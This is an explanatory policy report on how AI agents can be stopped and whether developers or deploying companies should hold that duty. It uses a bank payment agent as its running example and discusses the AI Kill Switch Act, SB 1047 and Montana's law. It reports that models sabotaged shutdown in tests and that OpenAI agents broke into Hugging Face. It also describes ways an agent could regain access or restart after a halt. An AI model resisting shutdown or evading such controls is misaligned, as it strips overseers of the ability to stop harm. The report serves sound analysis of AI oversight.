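# Who should be able to shut down an AI system: the developer or the company that deploys it

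## What stopping an AI system involves and who controls each part

Companies increasingly use AI systems that act as well as answer questions. A company can connect such a system to its accounts, records and email and let it work with little supervision. If the system starts to do harm, someone must be able to stop it. Several companies are usually involved. The developer trains the model, the network that produces the outputs. The deployer uses that model in its own product or operations. A host, often a cloud provider, owns servers that run the model or the software around it. Each can stop part of the system, and lawmakers in the United States, Europe and Asia have begun to write rules about which of them must do so.

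A bank might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them with purchase orders, makes the payments and emails suppliers when the figures disagree. The bank buys access to the model from the developer that trained it. The developer runs the model on its own servers to respond to the bank's requests, a process called inference. The bank's staff wrote the agent program, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions it requests. They run this program on machines rented from a cloud host. The bank also issued the program's credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys it uses to access the payment system, the ledger and the mail server. The AI system includes all of these parts. The developer controls the model and the servers it runs on, the bank controls the program and its credentials, and the host controls the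 machines that run the program.

Other arrangements divide control differently. In the service described in Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, Anthropic supplies the agent program as well as the model, and the customer chooses whether the agent's commands run in Anthropic's cloud or on the customer's own machines. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Claude through its own platform, which puts a host between the developer and the deployer. A bank could also download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and run it without the developer. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of controls on models in use, Ansari (2026) describes these roles as separating at inference, when a model is run, because the company that trained the model need not be the one that serves it, and the user is separate from both.

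### From request to action

A model's output is text. When an agent needs to act, the model includes in that text a structured request that names a tool and gives the details to pass to it. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own." In the bank's case, the program sends the model an invoice and a list of the tools it may request. The model responds with a request to look up the purchase order. The program runs the lookup, then calls the model again with the result and the whole exchange so far. The model then requests a payment, giving an amount and an account number, and the program makes the payment with the bank's key. The program reports the result in a third call, the model returns a closing message with no further request, and the loop ends. The bank's agent therefore stops working if the program stops calling the model.

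The arrangement is the same when the model comes through a cloud company. AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* describes a process in which the customer runs the tool and passes back the result. However, Anthropic runs a few tools itself, including web search and code execution, and one call from the customer can trigger several searches on Anthropic's servers before any answer comes back. If the bank's agent searches the web to check a supplier's address, the developer runs the search, but the bank's program still makes the payment.

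The legal scholar Oren Perez bases his account of shutdown in *The Law of Stop* (2026) on this division. The agent program is conventional software, so conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection will stop it, whatever the model produces. Designers of agent software use the same division for everyday control. In *Agentao* (2026), a design for such a program, the model may propose an action, but the surrounding software determines whether and how to execute it.

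An outside halt matters because telling a model to stop is unreliable. Perez cites experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most resisted more often when the researchers moved that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above anything a user types. These situations were contrived; in a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16%. A model can resist only through a program that carries out its requests, but this limit offers no protection if the program can reach the controls meant to stop it. If the bank's agent holds a key that lets it create new keys or start new servers, it can use that key to regain access or start running again after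 a halt.

### Six places to halt the agent

Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt a running agent. The table applies them to the bank.

| Place | What stops | What carries on | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Requests the model has already issued | Developer |
| The interfaces to tools and services | The agent's use of that tool | The program, which may retry or take another route | Bank |
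| The program's server | The agent program | The model, for everyone else who calls it; the program too, if it starts again elsewhere | Bank or host |
| The model's servers | Answers to any request sent there | The program, with tool calls already issued | Developer |
| The processors | Computing that needs the withheld chips | Chips already in use, since export controls govern purchase and not operation | Chip maker or regulator |
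| The power supply | The equipment at that site | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere; the logs may not survive | Utility or data centre |

The developer controls the first and fourth places, where it can either refuse calls from the bank alone or take down servers that many customers depend on. Ansari reviewed the documentation of four large suppliers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS) and found that all of them had access controls and rate limits for individual customers. Anthropic's published policy is to throttle a customer first, then suspend and finally terminate its access. Throttling does little to stop an agent that makes payments. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 50 requests a minute, so at three calls per invoice the bank's agent could still make sixteen payments a minute. Even refusing all further calls doesn't cancel the tool requests in the model's last reply.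 One reply can contain several, so if the developer cuts the bank off just after the model has requested five payments, the program still has all five requests.

At the interfaces, the bank can act more narrowly by removing the payment tool and leaving the rest of the agent running. However, the agent may keep trying to make the blocked call. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports tests in which a software gate refused 63 tool calls across 29 turns, and the agent tried again after the refusal in 22 of those turns. Nearly all of the refused calls would have repeated a completed step, so the retries are not evidence that the agent was trying to get around the block. For a payment agent, though, repeating a completed step would mean a second payment. Retries do no harm while the gate holds, but a second route to the same account would let the payment through.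 Revoking the credential is therefore a stronger measure than removing the tool, because the payment system then rejects that key whichever way the request arrives. Hosts have begun to support this by giving each agent its own identity. AWS ties these identities to the directory a company already uses to manage its logins, and lets agents reach outside services with separate keys.

Hosts offer a command to stop a program on its server. AWS's *Stop a running session* describes an operation that ends an agent's session immediately. The person who calls it needs the right permission, the address of the agent's runtime and the session's identifier, details that are harder to find in an emergency. One customer's complaint, *Runaway Agent Issue*, describes the command failing. An agent caught in a loop ran for about 58 minutes and cost $72.67, and the underlying machine kept calling the model even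 though AWS's system listed the session as terminated. The customer finally withdrew the agent's permission to call the model. That took effect within about a minute, but it would also have broken every other session that shared the permission. This is a single unconfirmed account, but it illustrates a control missing from the table's first row, which is the deployer's ability to cut off its own calls to the model without waiting for the developer.

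Ending a session also doesn't cancel future scheduled runs. Anthropic lets customers schedule recurring runs of an agent, so if a bank stops tonight's run without deleting the schedule, another may start in the morning.

Shutting off the processors or the power supply is a less precise way to stop a system. The agent program and the model ordinarily run on different firms' servers, so there are at least two power supplies, and cutting either would also halt other customers' work. Perez describes proposals for chips that run only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing a licence, so they would stop by default. No law in his survey covers the processors, the power supply or the servers on which a deployment runs. He does not regard the six places as a complete list. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents under test passed messages to one another through a shared store of software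 components, and Perez now counts the channel between agents as another place to interrupt them.

The bank has the most precise controls over its own agent. It can revoke the payment key, stop the program, delete the schedule and end its calls to the model without affecting anyone else. If the same fault appears in the agents of two hundred banks, each bank can stop only its own agent, while the developer can cut off model access for all of them at once.

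### What no halt undoes

A halt at any of these places stops further action by the part it reaches, but doesn't reverse what has already left the system. Perez lists messages, orders, payments, calendar and database entries, and changes to records, including records in systems the deployer owns. Some of these effects are finished and others are still under way. If the bank's agent submits a batch of payments at six in the evening for settlement at midnight, and the bank stops the agent at seven, the money still moves at midnight unless someone withdraws the batch.

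Stopping an agent at the wrong time can cause damage. If the agent has paid an invoice but has not yet marked it as paid in the ledger, the clerk or restarted agent that takes over sees an open invoice and pays it again. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a halted system, and whatever depends on it, does no further harm. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems in a safe state, but it does not define the term. Perez observes that what counts as a safe state for an agent depends on which of the six places someone stopped it and on what they preserved at each step. For the bank, it would include a reconciled ledger and a list of the payments still in the queue.

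The faster an AI system acts, the more effects remain after it is stopped. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Stopping the agent does not bring the holdings back, and reversing completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete. At the bank's rate of sixteen payments a minute, stopping the system ten minutes late lets another 160 payments through.

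Perez proposes delaying the point at which an agent's actions become final. For certain actions, the law could require an interval between the instruction and its irreversible effect, so that a bank holds a transfer before settling it or keeps a deleted file recoverable. He would limit these delays to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. He would also have institutions keep offline copies of essential records, where the agent can't reach them. These measures would make a late shutdown more useful, whoever carries it out.

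### Capability, authority and duty

Stopping an AI system involves capability, authority and duty, which the law has to settle separately, although the phrase "kill switch" suggests a single device. Shutdown capability is the technical means to stop a system. Authority is the right to use that means, or to order someone else to use it, even if others object. Duty is the obligation to stop the system, so failing to do so is a breach.

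People can have the capability and authority to stop a machine without it being their job to do so, even when the machine is as simple to stop as an escalator. Perez recounts the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, early one morning in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. A marked stop button was within reach and anyone was allowed to press it, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived. McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

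Control is more divided at the bank. A night-shift clerk who sees the agent pay the same supplier for the fifth time has no login that could stop it. The engineer on call can revoke the payment key but may need a manager's approval first. The developer can refuse the bank's calls to the model, and its contract may permit this, but it may have no obligation to act or even to notice the problem. A financial regulator might order a halt without controlling any of the six places. Perez does not think one body needs both the authority and the capability to stop a system, because a regulator can order a company to use a control that the law requires the company to maintain. But someone has to deliberately connect the two, and his study of recorded AI incidents found some cases in which the capability was missing and others in which the authority was missing.

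Existing and proposed laws cover different parts of stopping an AI system. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a way to stop it, and requires the deployer to suspend use when it has reason to think there is a risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would make large developers responsible for the shutdown capability. The question is whether the law should require developers to build and keep a shutdown capability for their models, or leave emergency stops to the companies that deploy them.

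One answer is that developers must be able to shut the system down, because a fault in a model can affect every customer at once and only the developer can cut them all off together. Another is that deployers should have this ability, because they control what the agent can access and know what will break when it stops. A third is to divide the duty, so that each company maintains a way to stop the parts it controls and the law specifies who must act and when.

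## The case for requiring developers to build in shutdown

Companies that use a model through its developer's servers share one trained network, so a fault in that network can affect all of them at once. Supporters of requiring developers to build in shutdown base their case on this shared risk. Their main proposal in the United States is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require the companies that offer the most powerful AI systems to keep a way to halt them. Five groups that campaign on AI policy support the bill: the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute.

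### One fault, many customers

Suppose the developer updates its model one evening, and the new version mistakes a supplier's running balance for the amount due on a common invoice layout. Two hundred banks begin to overpay that night. Each bank can revoke its own agent's payment key, but its staff must first notice the overpayments, trace them to the agent and find someone with the authority to stop it. If each bank has a 95% chance of doing this within an hour, about ten will still be overpaying after an hour. The banks can't correct the fault because they can't change the model, but the developer can withdraw the update for all two hundred in one step.

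Another shared fault, this one open to misuse, came to light in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Researchers at Amazon found a way round these filters, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Customers could not repair the filters, which belonged to the developer. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from the model, Anthropic withdrew it from everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. According to Perez, the company then trained a classifier to block the bypass and redeployed the model worldwide on 1 July. The episode supports the claim that a developer can halt a hosted model for every customer and repair it before bringing it back. But Anthropic lacked a narrower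 measure, so users with no part in the problem lost access for up to nineteen days.

Small deployers may have no working way to stop an AI system themselves. A bank has engineers on call, but a dental practice with a booking agent may have none, and may not know where the agent runs or which credentials it holds. There is little direct evidence about such firms. The closest evidence is Perez's study of AI harms, which used two language models to code about 1,400 recorded incidents. Perez found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, the gap was mostly in technical capacity for agentic systems, and mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms. The study breaks down its results by kind of harm and system, not by company size, so they make the worry about small deployers plausible but don't confirm it.

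Large developers can already halt the models they host, but no law guarantees that they can, argues Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A developer could let the capability lapse, or release a system without it, and break no rule. When the bill appeared, the German broadcaster DW pointed out that the industry's existing commitment on checks before release is voluntary and includes no kill switch. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. The argument is precautionary, however, as none of the statements that Lieu's office published names a developer that tried to halt a hosted model and failed.

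Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, adds that developers who can shut down their agents will release products sooner and win customers. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says. If he is right, developers already have a commercial reason to build in shutdown, and there is less need for a law requiring it. The case for a legal duty is stronger where the harm falls on outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. It could expel the agents from its own systems, but it did not know where they came from and could not halt them at the source.

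Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though that leaves open who should decide to use it. Supporters of a developer duty agree that the developer should hold the technical means, but they differ on who should make that decision. Connor Leahy of ControlAI and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute stress that the government needs the power to deactivate dangerous systems. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who has his own kill-switch bill, would leave activation to the companies that develop the systems, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

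### From throttling to a full stop

A developer whose only option is to shut a model down for everyone has good reason to hesitate. Less drastic measures let the developer act earlier and on weaker evidence. The table lists the main measures from mild to severe, with their effects on the bank's payment agent.

| Measure | What the developer does | Effect on the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Answers fewer requests a minute | Payments slow down but continue |
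| Disable a capability | Blocks one kind of request or tool use | The agent may still read invoices but can't get the model to request a payment |
| Suspend an account | Refuses calls from one key, project or customer | The agent gets no new output; other customers notice nothing |
| Return to an earlier version | Sends requests to the previous model | The agent keeps working, without the new fault but perhaps with old ones |
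| Stop inference | Answers no requests to the model from anyone | Every agent that depends on the model gets no new output |

Throttling slows a large customer more than a small one. Ansari records that Anthropic's fourth tier allows 4,000 requests a minute, so moving a bank from there to the lowest paid tier would cut its agent from about 1,300 payments a minute to 16. All four suppliers in Ansari's survey document the error message that a program receives when it exceeds its limit. The program can then wait and try again, so throttling gives investigators time but doesn't cancel any payments.

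A developer can use a filter to disable a capability only if the filter runs where the customer can't switch it off, as Fable 5's classifiers did. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers. Google keeps some filters fixed but lets customers set the thresholds for four categories of harmful content. AWS sells a filter that the customer configures, and OpenAI offers a free checking service that the customer's program has to call. If the customer can loosen a filter or leave it out, the deployer controls it, even if the developer wrote it.

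Suspension can be fairly precise. Ansari describes access controls that apply to a whole organisation, a project or a single key. If the bank gives its payment agent a separate key, the developer can refuse that key and leave the bank's customer-service assistant running. If the two programs share a key, refusing it stops both.

Returning to an earlier version preserves the most work, provided the developer still has that version ready to run and it doesn't have the same fault. The bank's staff may have written their agent's instructions for the newer model, so a sudden change could introduce new errors. Ansari treats rollback as something a supplier could build from the tools it already uses to release models, though a rollback built this way would not yet be a tested emergency procedure.

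Ansari's survey groups the more drastic measures under an "off-switch" for inference, which includes limiting access in response to misuse, suspending a customer, retiring a model version on a published timetable, and terminating the platform in a catastrophe. Each of the four suppliers documents only some of these measures. Anthropic has the clearest procedure for misuse, which escalates from throttling to termination. OpenAI promises notice by email and on a web page before it retires a model. AWS and Google have standard procedures for withdrawing services, and Google adds rules on consent and revocation for certain advanced models, including Claude Mythos and Fable.

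Much of this documentation therefore concerns planned retirement, in which customers get notice and time to move. An emergency stop may give them neither. Ansari still rates the off-switch "currently deployable", which on the survey's scale means that a major supplier has the technical basis in commercial use. The rating does not show whether the procedure would satisfy a regulator. It also assumes a cooperative deployer and an ordinary user, and it is lower if someone retrains the model to evade controls. The finding still helps supporters of a legal duty, because they are asking large suppliers to complete and maintain something that already exists in part, which makes the duty look feasible.

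### A stop outside the model

Every measure in the table acts on the service around the model: its servers, accounts, filters and version settings. Training a model to accept shutdown is a different project. The research Perez cites on it includes Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which looks for ways to keep a learning agent from learning to avoid interruption. It also includes Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), which examines why an agent that pursues its goals competently may have reason to prevent its own shutdown, and what preferences would remove that reason.

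Progress on that problem would make any stop safer to use, but a law that relied on it would need a property that developers can't yet guarantee. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, as Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* noted, so the stop cannot depend on the model's cooperation. If the server blocks requests before they reach the model, the model has no chance to resist.

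### From a research paper to SB 1047

The idea of a graduated response by developers comes from *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper adapts incident response from cybersecurity to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. A developer's options include restricting particular users, limiting how often people can call the model, restricting its capabilities or uses, and shutting it down fully. The developer would prepare these measures in advance, monitor for trouble, carry out the chosen measure, and then recover and learn from the incident.

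The paper recommends that developers keep control over access to their models, because none of the measures works without it. It also recommends that developers establish with downstream companies, before anything goes wrong, that they may take these measures. A bank that has agreed to a possible suspension can prepare a manual process for paying suppliers. The paper applies only to models that people reach through an interface the developer or another upstream company controls, not to models that anyone can download.

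California's legislature tried to turn part of this into law in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown," which meant stopping the model's training, and stopping the model and its derivatives wherever the developer controlled them. The developer would also have had to state the conditions under which it would use this ability. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models.

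Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection is relevant to the developer duty because a model's size is a rough guide to how many customers share a fault, but the harm in any one place depends on what the deployer has connected to the model. The next year California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but contains no shutdown duty. Perez finds that state AI statutes likewise require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no one the power to interrupt a running system.

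### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The federal bill revives the shutdown duty and adds the graduated approach. The section that the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), now before the U.S. Congress, would insert into the Homeland Security Act even has the phrase "graduated deployment-corrections framework" in its heading. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Those rules would require each covered company to maintain the technical capability to:

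- stop inference of its covered technology;
- terminate users' access to it;
- suspend access for an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk of a serious incident, a breach of law or a breach of the terms of service;
- shut the technology down.

The power to suspend a pattern of use suits a shared fault best. With the misread invoices, a developer could refuse requests for payments based on that invoice layout at all two hundred banks without interrupting the banks' other work. This power is harder to build than an account suspension because the developer must recognise the pattern in requests as they arrive.

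Lieu's office lists throttling among the abilities that the bill would require, but the bill's text only requires the department to consider it when writing the rules. The department must also consider other graduated measures, which are restricting a capability and moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. It must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, too. A final rule could therefore require all of these measures or only the four listed capabilities.

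The bill does not define "shut down", so it is unclear how shutting a technology down differs from stopping its inference. Covered technology includes software that uses AI to operate autonomously, so where the developer also supplies the agent program, shutting down might mean halting that program as well as the model. SB 1047 required a developer to be able to act "promptly", but the federal bill sets no speed for its four capabilities and requires no drills. The department would publish voluntary standards for shutdown within 180 days, so they could appear three months after the binding rules.

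A company that lacked the required capability would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. Defying an emergency government order would cost up to $20 million a day. A company could avoid the penalty for a minor violation or a technical defect by correcting it within 30 days of discovery. At the maximum rate, a year without the capability would cost $730 million. That is more than the $500 million in annual revenue that brings a company under the bill, but about 1.5% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion.

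### Which companies the bill covers

Lieu's office describes the bill as a duty on developers, but it could also apply to companies that have not trained a model. To be a "covered entity", a company would have to operate a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one, and make that technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A technology is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing.

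The bank meets the condition on operation because its payment agent incorporates a covered model. It fails the others because it uses the agent internally and earns nothing from selling access to it. Even $500 million saved in clerks' wages would not count as revenue. If the bank put a free assistant in its mobile app, it might be offering the technology to others, but it would still need to earn the required revenue from it. Most large deployers would be exempt for these reasons, no matter how much harm their agents could do.

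On a plain reading, the bill covers a software company that earns $500 million a year from an assistant built on another company's model, because it operates a system that incorporates the model, offers it as a hosted service and earns enough from it. AWS could qualify in the same way through the models it sells on its platform, including those it didn't train. The bill would not cover a company because of a model it spent $200 million training but used only in its own offices. In effect, the duty falls on large sellers of AI services, many of which are developers. That fits the supporters' reasoning fairly well, since whoever serves a model to customers can stop serving it. But a software company that buys its model from someone else can halt only its own product, so a fault in the model would still affect every other buyer.

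The revenue condition is also unclear about new models, since a model released this June earned nothing last year. If "such technology" means each model separately, every new model would be exempt in its first calendar year, when its faults are least known. If it means all of a company's covered models together, an established developer would be covered from the first day of a new release, and only a newcomer would get the initial exemption. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, and the department could settle the question, because the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule every year. When it does, it must consider the burden on small businesses and how companies make model weights available. Rep. Ted Lieu says, in an article his office reproduces, that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models.

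The bill also may not cover the event that gave it urgency. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and their announcement presents it as a response. But the break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, and the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" from the incidents it covers. That exclusion could be disputed, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have reached the open internet are no longer in one. The capability duty may also extend further than the incident rules. Whether a technology is covered depends only on the cost of computing, so a company that qualifies through its released models might have to be able to stop its unreleased ones too. SB 1047 was clearer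 because its definition of full shutdown included training and every covered model in the developer's control.

### The bill's prospects

At the end of November 2026 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January. Otherwise the bill will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be better placed to press for it then, because Democrats will hold the House majority and have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post in the chamber. On 1 December he also outlined a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure, which he plans to release by the end of the year. In *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, Saxena (2026) reports that Lieu thinks Congress should set broad standards and let agencies fill in the details, because requirements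 written into law may need revising as the technology changes. The Kill Switch Act follows that approach, which is why much of its scope depends on rules that nobody has written yet.

The Senate has moved no faster. Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that, shortly before he brought it forward, senators in both parties expected no AI bill to advance. On 16 September Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance his bill, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The Express Tribune reports that Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and that Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

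Paul also warned that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of prescriptions. Under the House bill they would not, because a medical practice falls far below the revenue threshold. But the practice would still lose its prescribing software's analysis if the developer stopped the underlying model.

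## The case for leaving failsafes to deploying companies

The main reason to leave emergency stops to the companies that deploy a model is that they see the staff, deadlines and other software that depend on its answers. The developer sees the requests that each customer sends but not what depends on the answers, so it can rarely tell what else will stop if it halts the model. This idea appears in state bills on AI in power plants and water systems, in lawyers' advice to companies, and in some of the opposition to the AI Kill Switch Act, though seldom as a proposal to give deployers sole responsibility for emergency stops.

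### What the deployer knows

Suppose the bank's payment agent begins to misread invoices on the last afternoon of the month. The developer may notice an unusual run of payment requests. The bank knows that one invoice comes from the firm that delivers cash to its branches, that this firm suspends deliveries when a payment is late, and that two clerks can still pay suppliers by hand. The bank can hold every payment above $10,000, have the clerks pay the cash firm, and let the agent keep reading and filing invoices. The developer can't make that choice because none of this information reaches its servers.

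Companies that sell agent software also may not know how each customer will use it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents thirty widely used agents from public sources and includes a case study of HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents from templates. Staufer, Feng and colleagues conclude that the platform behind this kind of product "cannot anticipate all deployment contexts." One customer may use a template to tidy a mailing list and another to update its main sales records, and a sudden halt would do more harm to the second.

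A company can also protect its own systems before anyone has found the source of a problem. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to OpenAI's own agents. The comparison is loose, since Hugging Face was the victim and OpenAI was both developer and deployer. But a bank that sees suspicious payments can block them without first knowing whether the model, the instructions or a forged invoice is at fault.

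Lawmakers have previously made companies responsible for being able to stop the machines they operate. Perez notes that in 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, so that the engineer could control the train's speed. Regulators already examine how banks, hospitals and power companies operate. A regulator that finds weak payment controls at a bank can press the bank to fix them without first acquiring powers over AI developers.

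Deployers may also have to pay for harm their AI systems cause. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026), Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says that some states will not accept a deployer's defence that it doesn't control the model. A company that expects to pay has a reason to keep a working failsafe. Bhargava advises chief information officers to build one into their own governance and decide in advance when to use it and how far to go. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article against the federal bill, also prefers "clear liability frameworks" to a mandated switch, though it does not propose that deployers control the failsafe instead. Liability is a weaker incentive where the people harmed are unlikely to sue or can't trace the harm to the company.

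### Six controls on the payment agent

The bank has six controls it can use without the developer's help. Suppose its agent normally makes four payments a minute, averaging $2,000 each. At two in the morning it starts paying invoices more than once, and the rate rises to sixteen a minute.

An automatic limit acts first because it doesn't wait for a person. The bank's normal payments come to $480,000 an hour, so it might set the payment system to refuse anything beyond $500,000 in each clock hour. The faulty agent reaches that limit after 250 payments, a little before 2:16. If the bank counted the previous sixty minutes instead, normal payments would already have used up most of the allowance and the faulty agent would trip the limit within a minute, but an ordinary rush at the end of the month might trip it too. Neither version catches a slow fault, such as an agent that pays one fraudulent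 supplier twice a day. The limit also has to be in the payment system, because a fault in the agent program may disable a limit kept there, or an agent with permission to edit its own settings may raise it.

The limit resets at three o'clock, so the engineer on call has about 44 minutes to revoke the agent's payment key. Revoking it should end the payments, but many systems exchange a long-lived key for a temporary pass, and some accept that pass until it expires, even after the key is revoked. A pass with half an hour left at three o'clock would allow another 480 payments at the faulty rate, unless the new hour's limit stopped them first. If the payroll software shares the key, the engineer may hesitate to revoke it, knowing that this would also stop the payroll.

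Next the engineer can close the tool gateway, which is software that routes agents' tool calls through one place where the bank can log or refuse them. Closing it cuts the agent off from the ledger and the mail server as well as the payment system, which matters if the agent has also been emailing suppliers about the extra payments. A gateway stops only the calls that go through it. Twenty of the thirty agents in the index support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, but vendors often promote their own connectors instead. If the bank built its gateway for the standard protocol, an agent that reaches the ledger through a vendor's connector could bypass it. So could an agent that can write and run its own code, if the network lets that code reach the ledger directly.

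Once the agent can no longer reach the money or the tools, the engineer can end its program. Leaving this step until last lets the engineer first copy the program's working records, which may be the only account of what it was trying to do. Companies often run important software under a supervisor, a small program that restarts anything that crashes. A supervisor can mistake a deliberate stop for a crash and restart the agent, so the engineer also has to disable the restart and stop any copies of the agent running on other machines.

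The bank must then clear the actions the agent has already queued. Staff list the payments awaiting settlement, compare them with the invoices and withdraw the duplicates. If they start before the agent loses access, it can refill the queue while they work. Withdrawing every payment is quicker but also cancels legitimate ones, and some suppliers may charge for late payment. Once a payment has settled in an account at another bank, staff can only ask for the money back.

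Finally, people take over the work. The agent pays four invoices a minute, or 240 an hour. A clerk who needs five minutes for each can pay twelve an hour, so matching the agent would take twenty clerks. The bank will probably pay only the urgent invoices and let the rest wait. Even that requires clerks who still have their own logins and remember the procedure, and a bank that dismissed its payments staff when it deployed the agent may have none.

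A bank that wrote its own agent program has all six controls. A bank that rents a finished agent from a vendor still controls its own credentials, payment limits and staff, but may depend on the vendor to stop the program. In either case, the developer can cut off the agent's access to the model, but it can't withdraw a queued payment or assign a clerk to take over the work.

### Montana's shutdown duty

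A bill in the Montana Legislature, the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), would have made several of these controls compulsory for deployers. Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, introduced it mainly to protect the use of computers from government restriction, but it also contained a safety rule for critical infrastructure. If an AI system wholly or partly controlled such a facility, the deployer had to be able to disable that control "and revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time." Before a full shutdown, the deployer had to consider what the shutdown might disrupt. It also had to keep a plan for running the facility without the AI system, and review and test that plan every year.

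This law largely adopted the case for deployer control. It placed a duty on whoever used the system, regardless of the model's size or the developer's revenue, and placed none on developers. The duty covered the means of stopping the system, the consequences of stopping it and the manual fallback.

MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that lawmakers removed the shutdown duty before Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on 16 April 2025. They replaced it with a duty to develop a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. A deployer may write this policy after deploying the system. The Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the section of the state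 code that now contains the duty, mentions neither shutdown nor testing, and a plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies it. A deployer that follows the federal framework closely may still have a way to stop the system, since Perez counts that framework among the instruments that mention interruption. But the act only requires deployers to consider the framework, and it sets no penalty for those who don't.

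The amendments also narrowed the rule to systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. The rule excludes systems intended for narrow procedural tasks. A power company's agent that matched invoices to purchase orders might therefore be exempt, while one that decided which neighbourhoods lose power in a shortage would probably be covered.

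Another change may affect future laws. The act requires any state or local restriction on the use of computing to be necessary and "narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." Zolnikov's draft listed examples of such interests, the first of which was ensuring that people could shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control. The enacted list replaces that example with the risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still defend a shutdown rule in court, but it would have to argue that the rule serves a compelling interest, which the draft would have established in advance.

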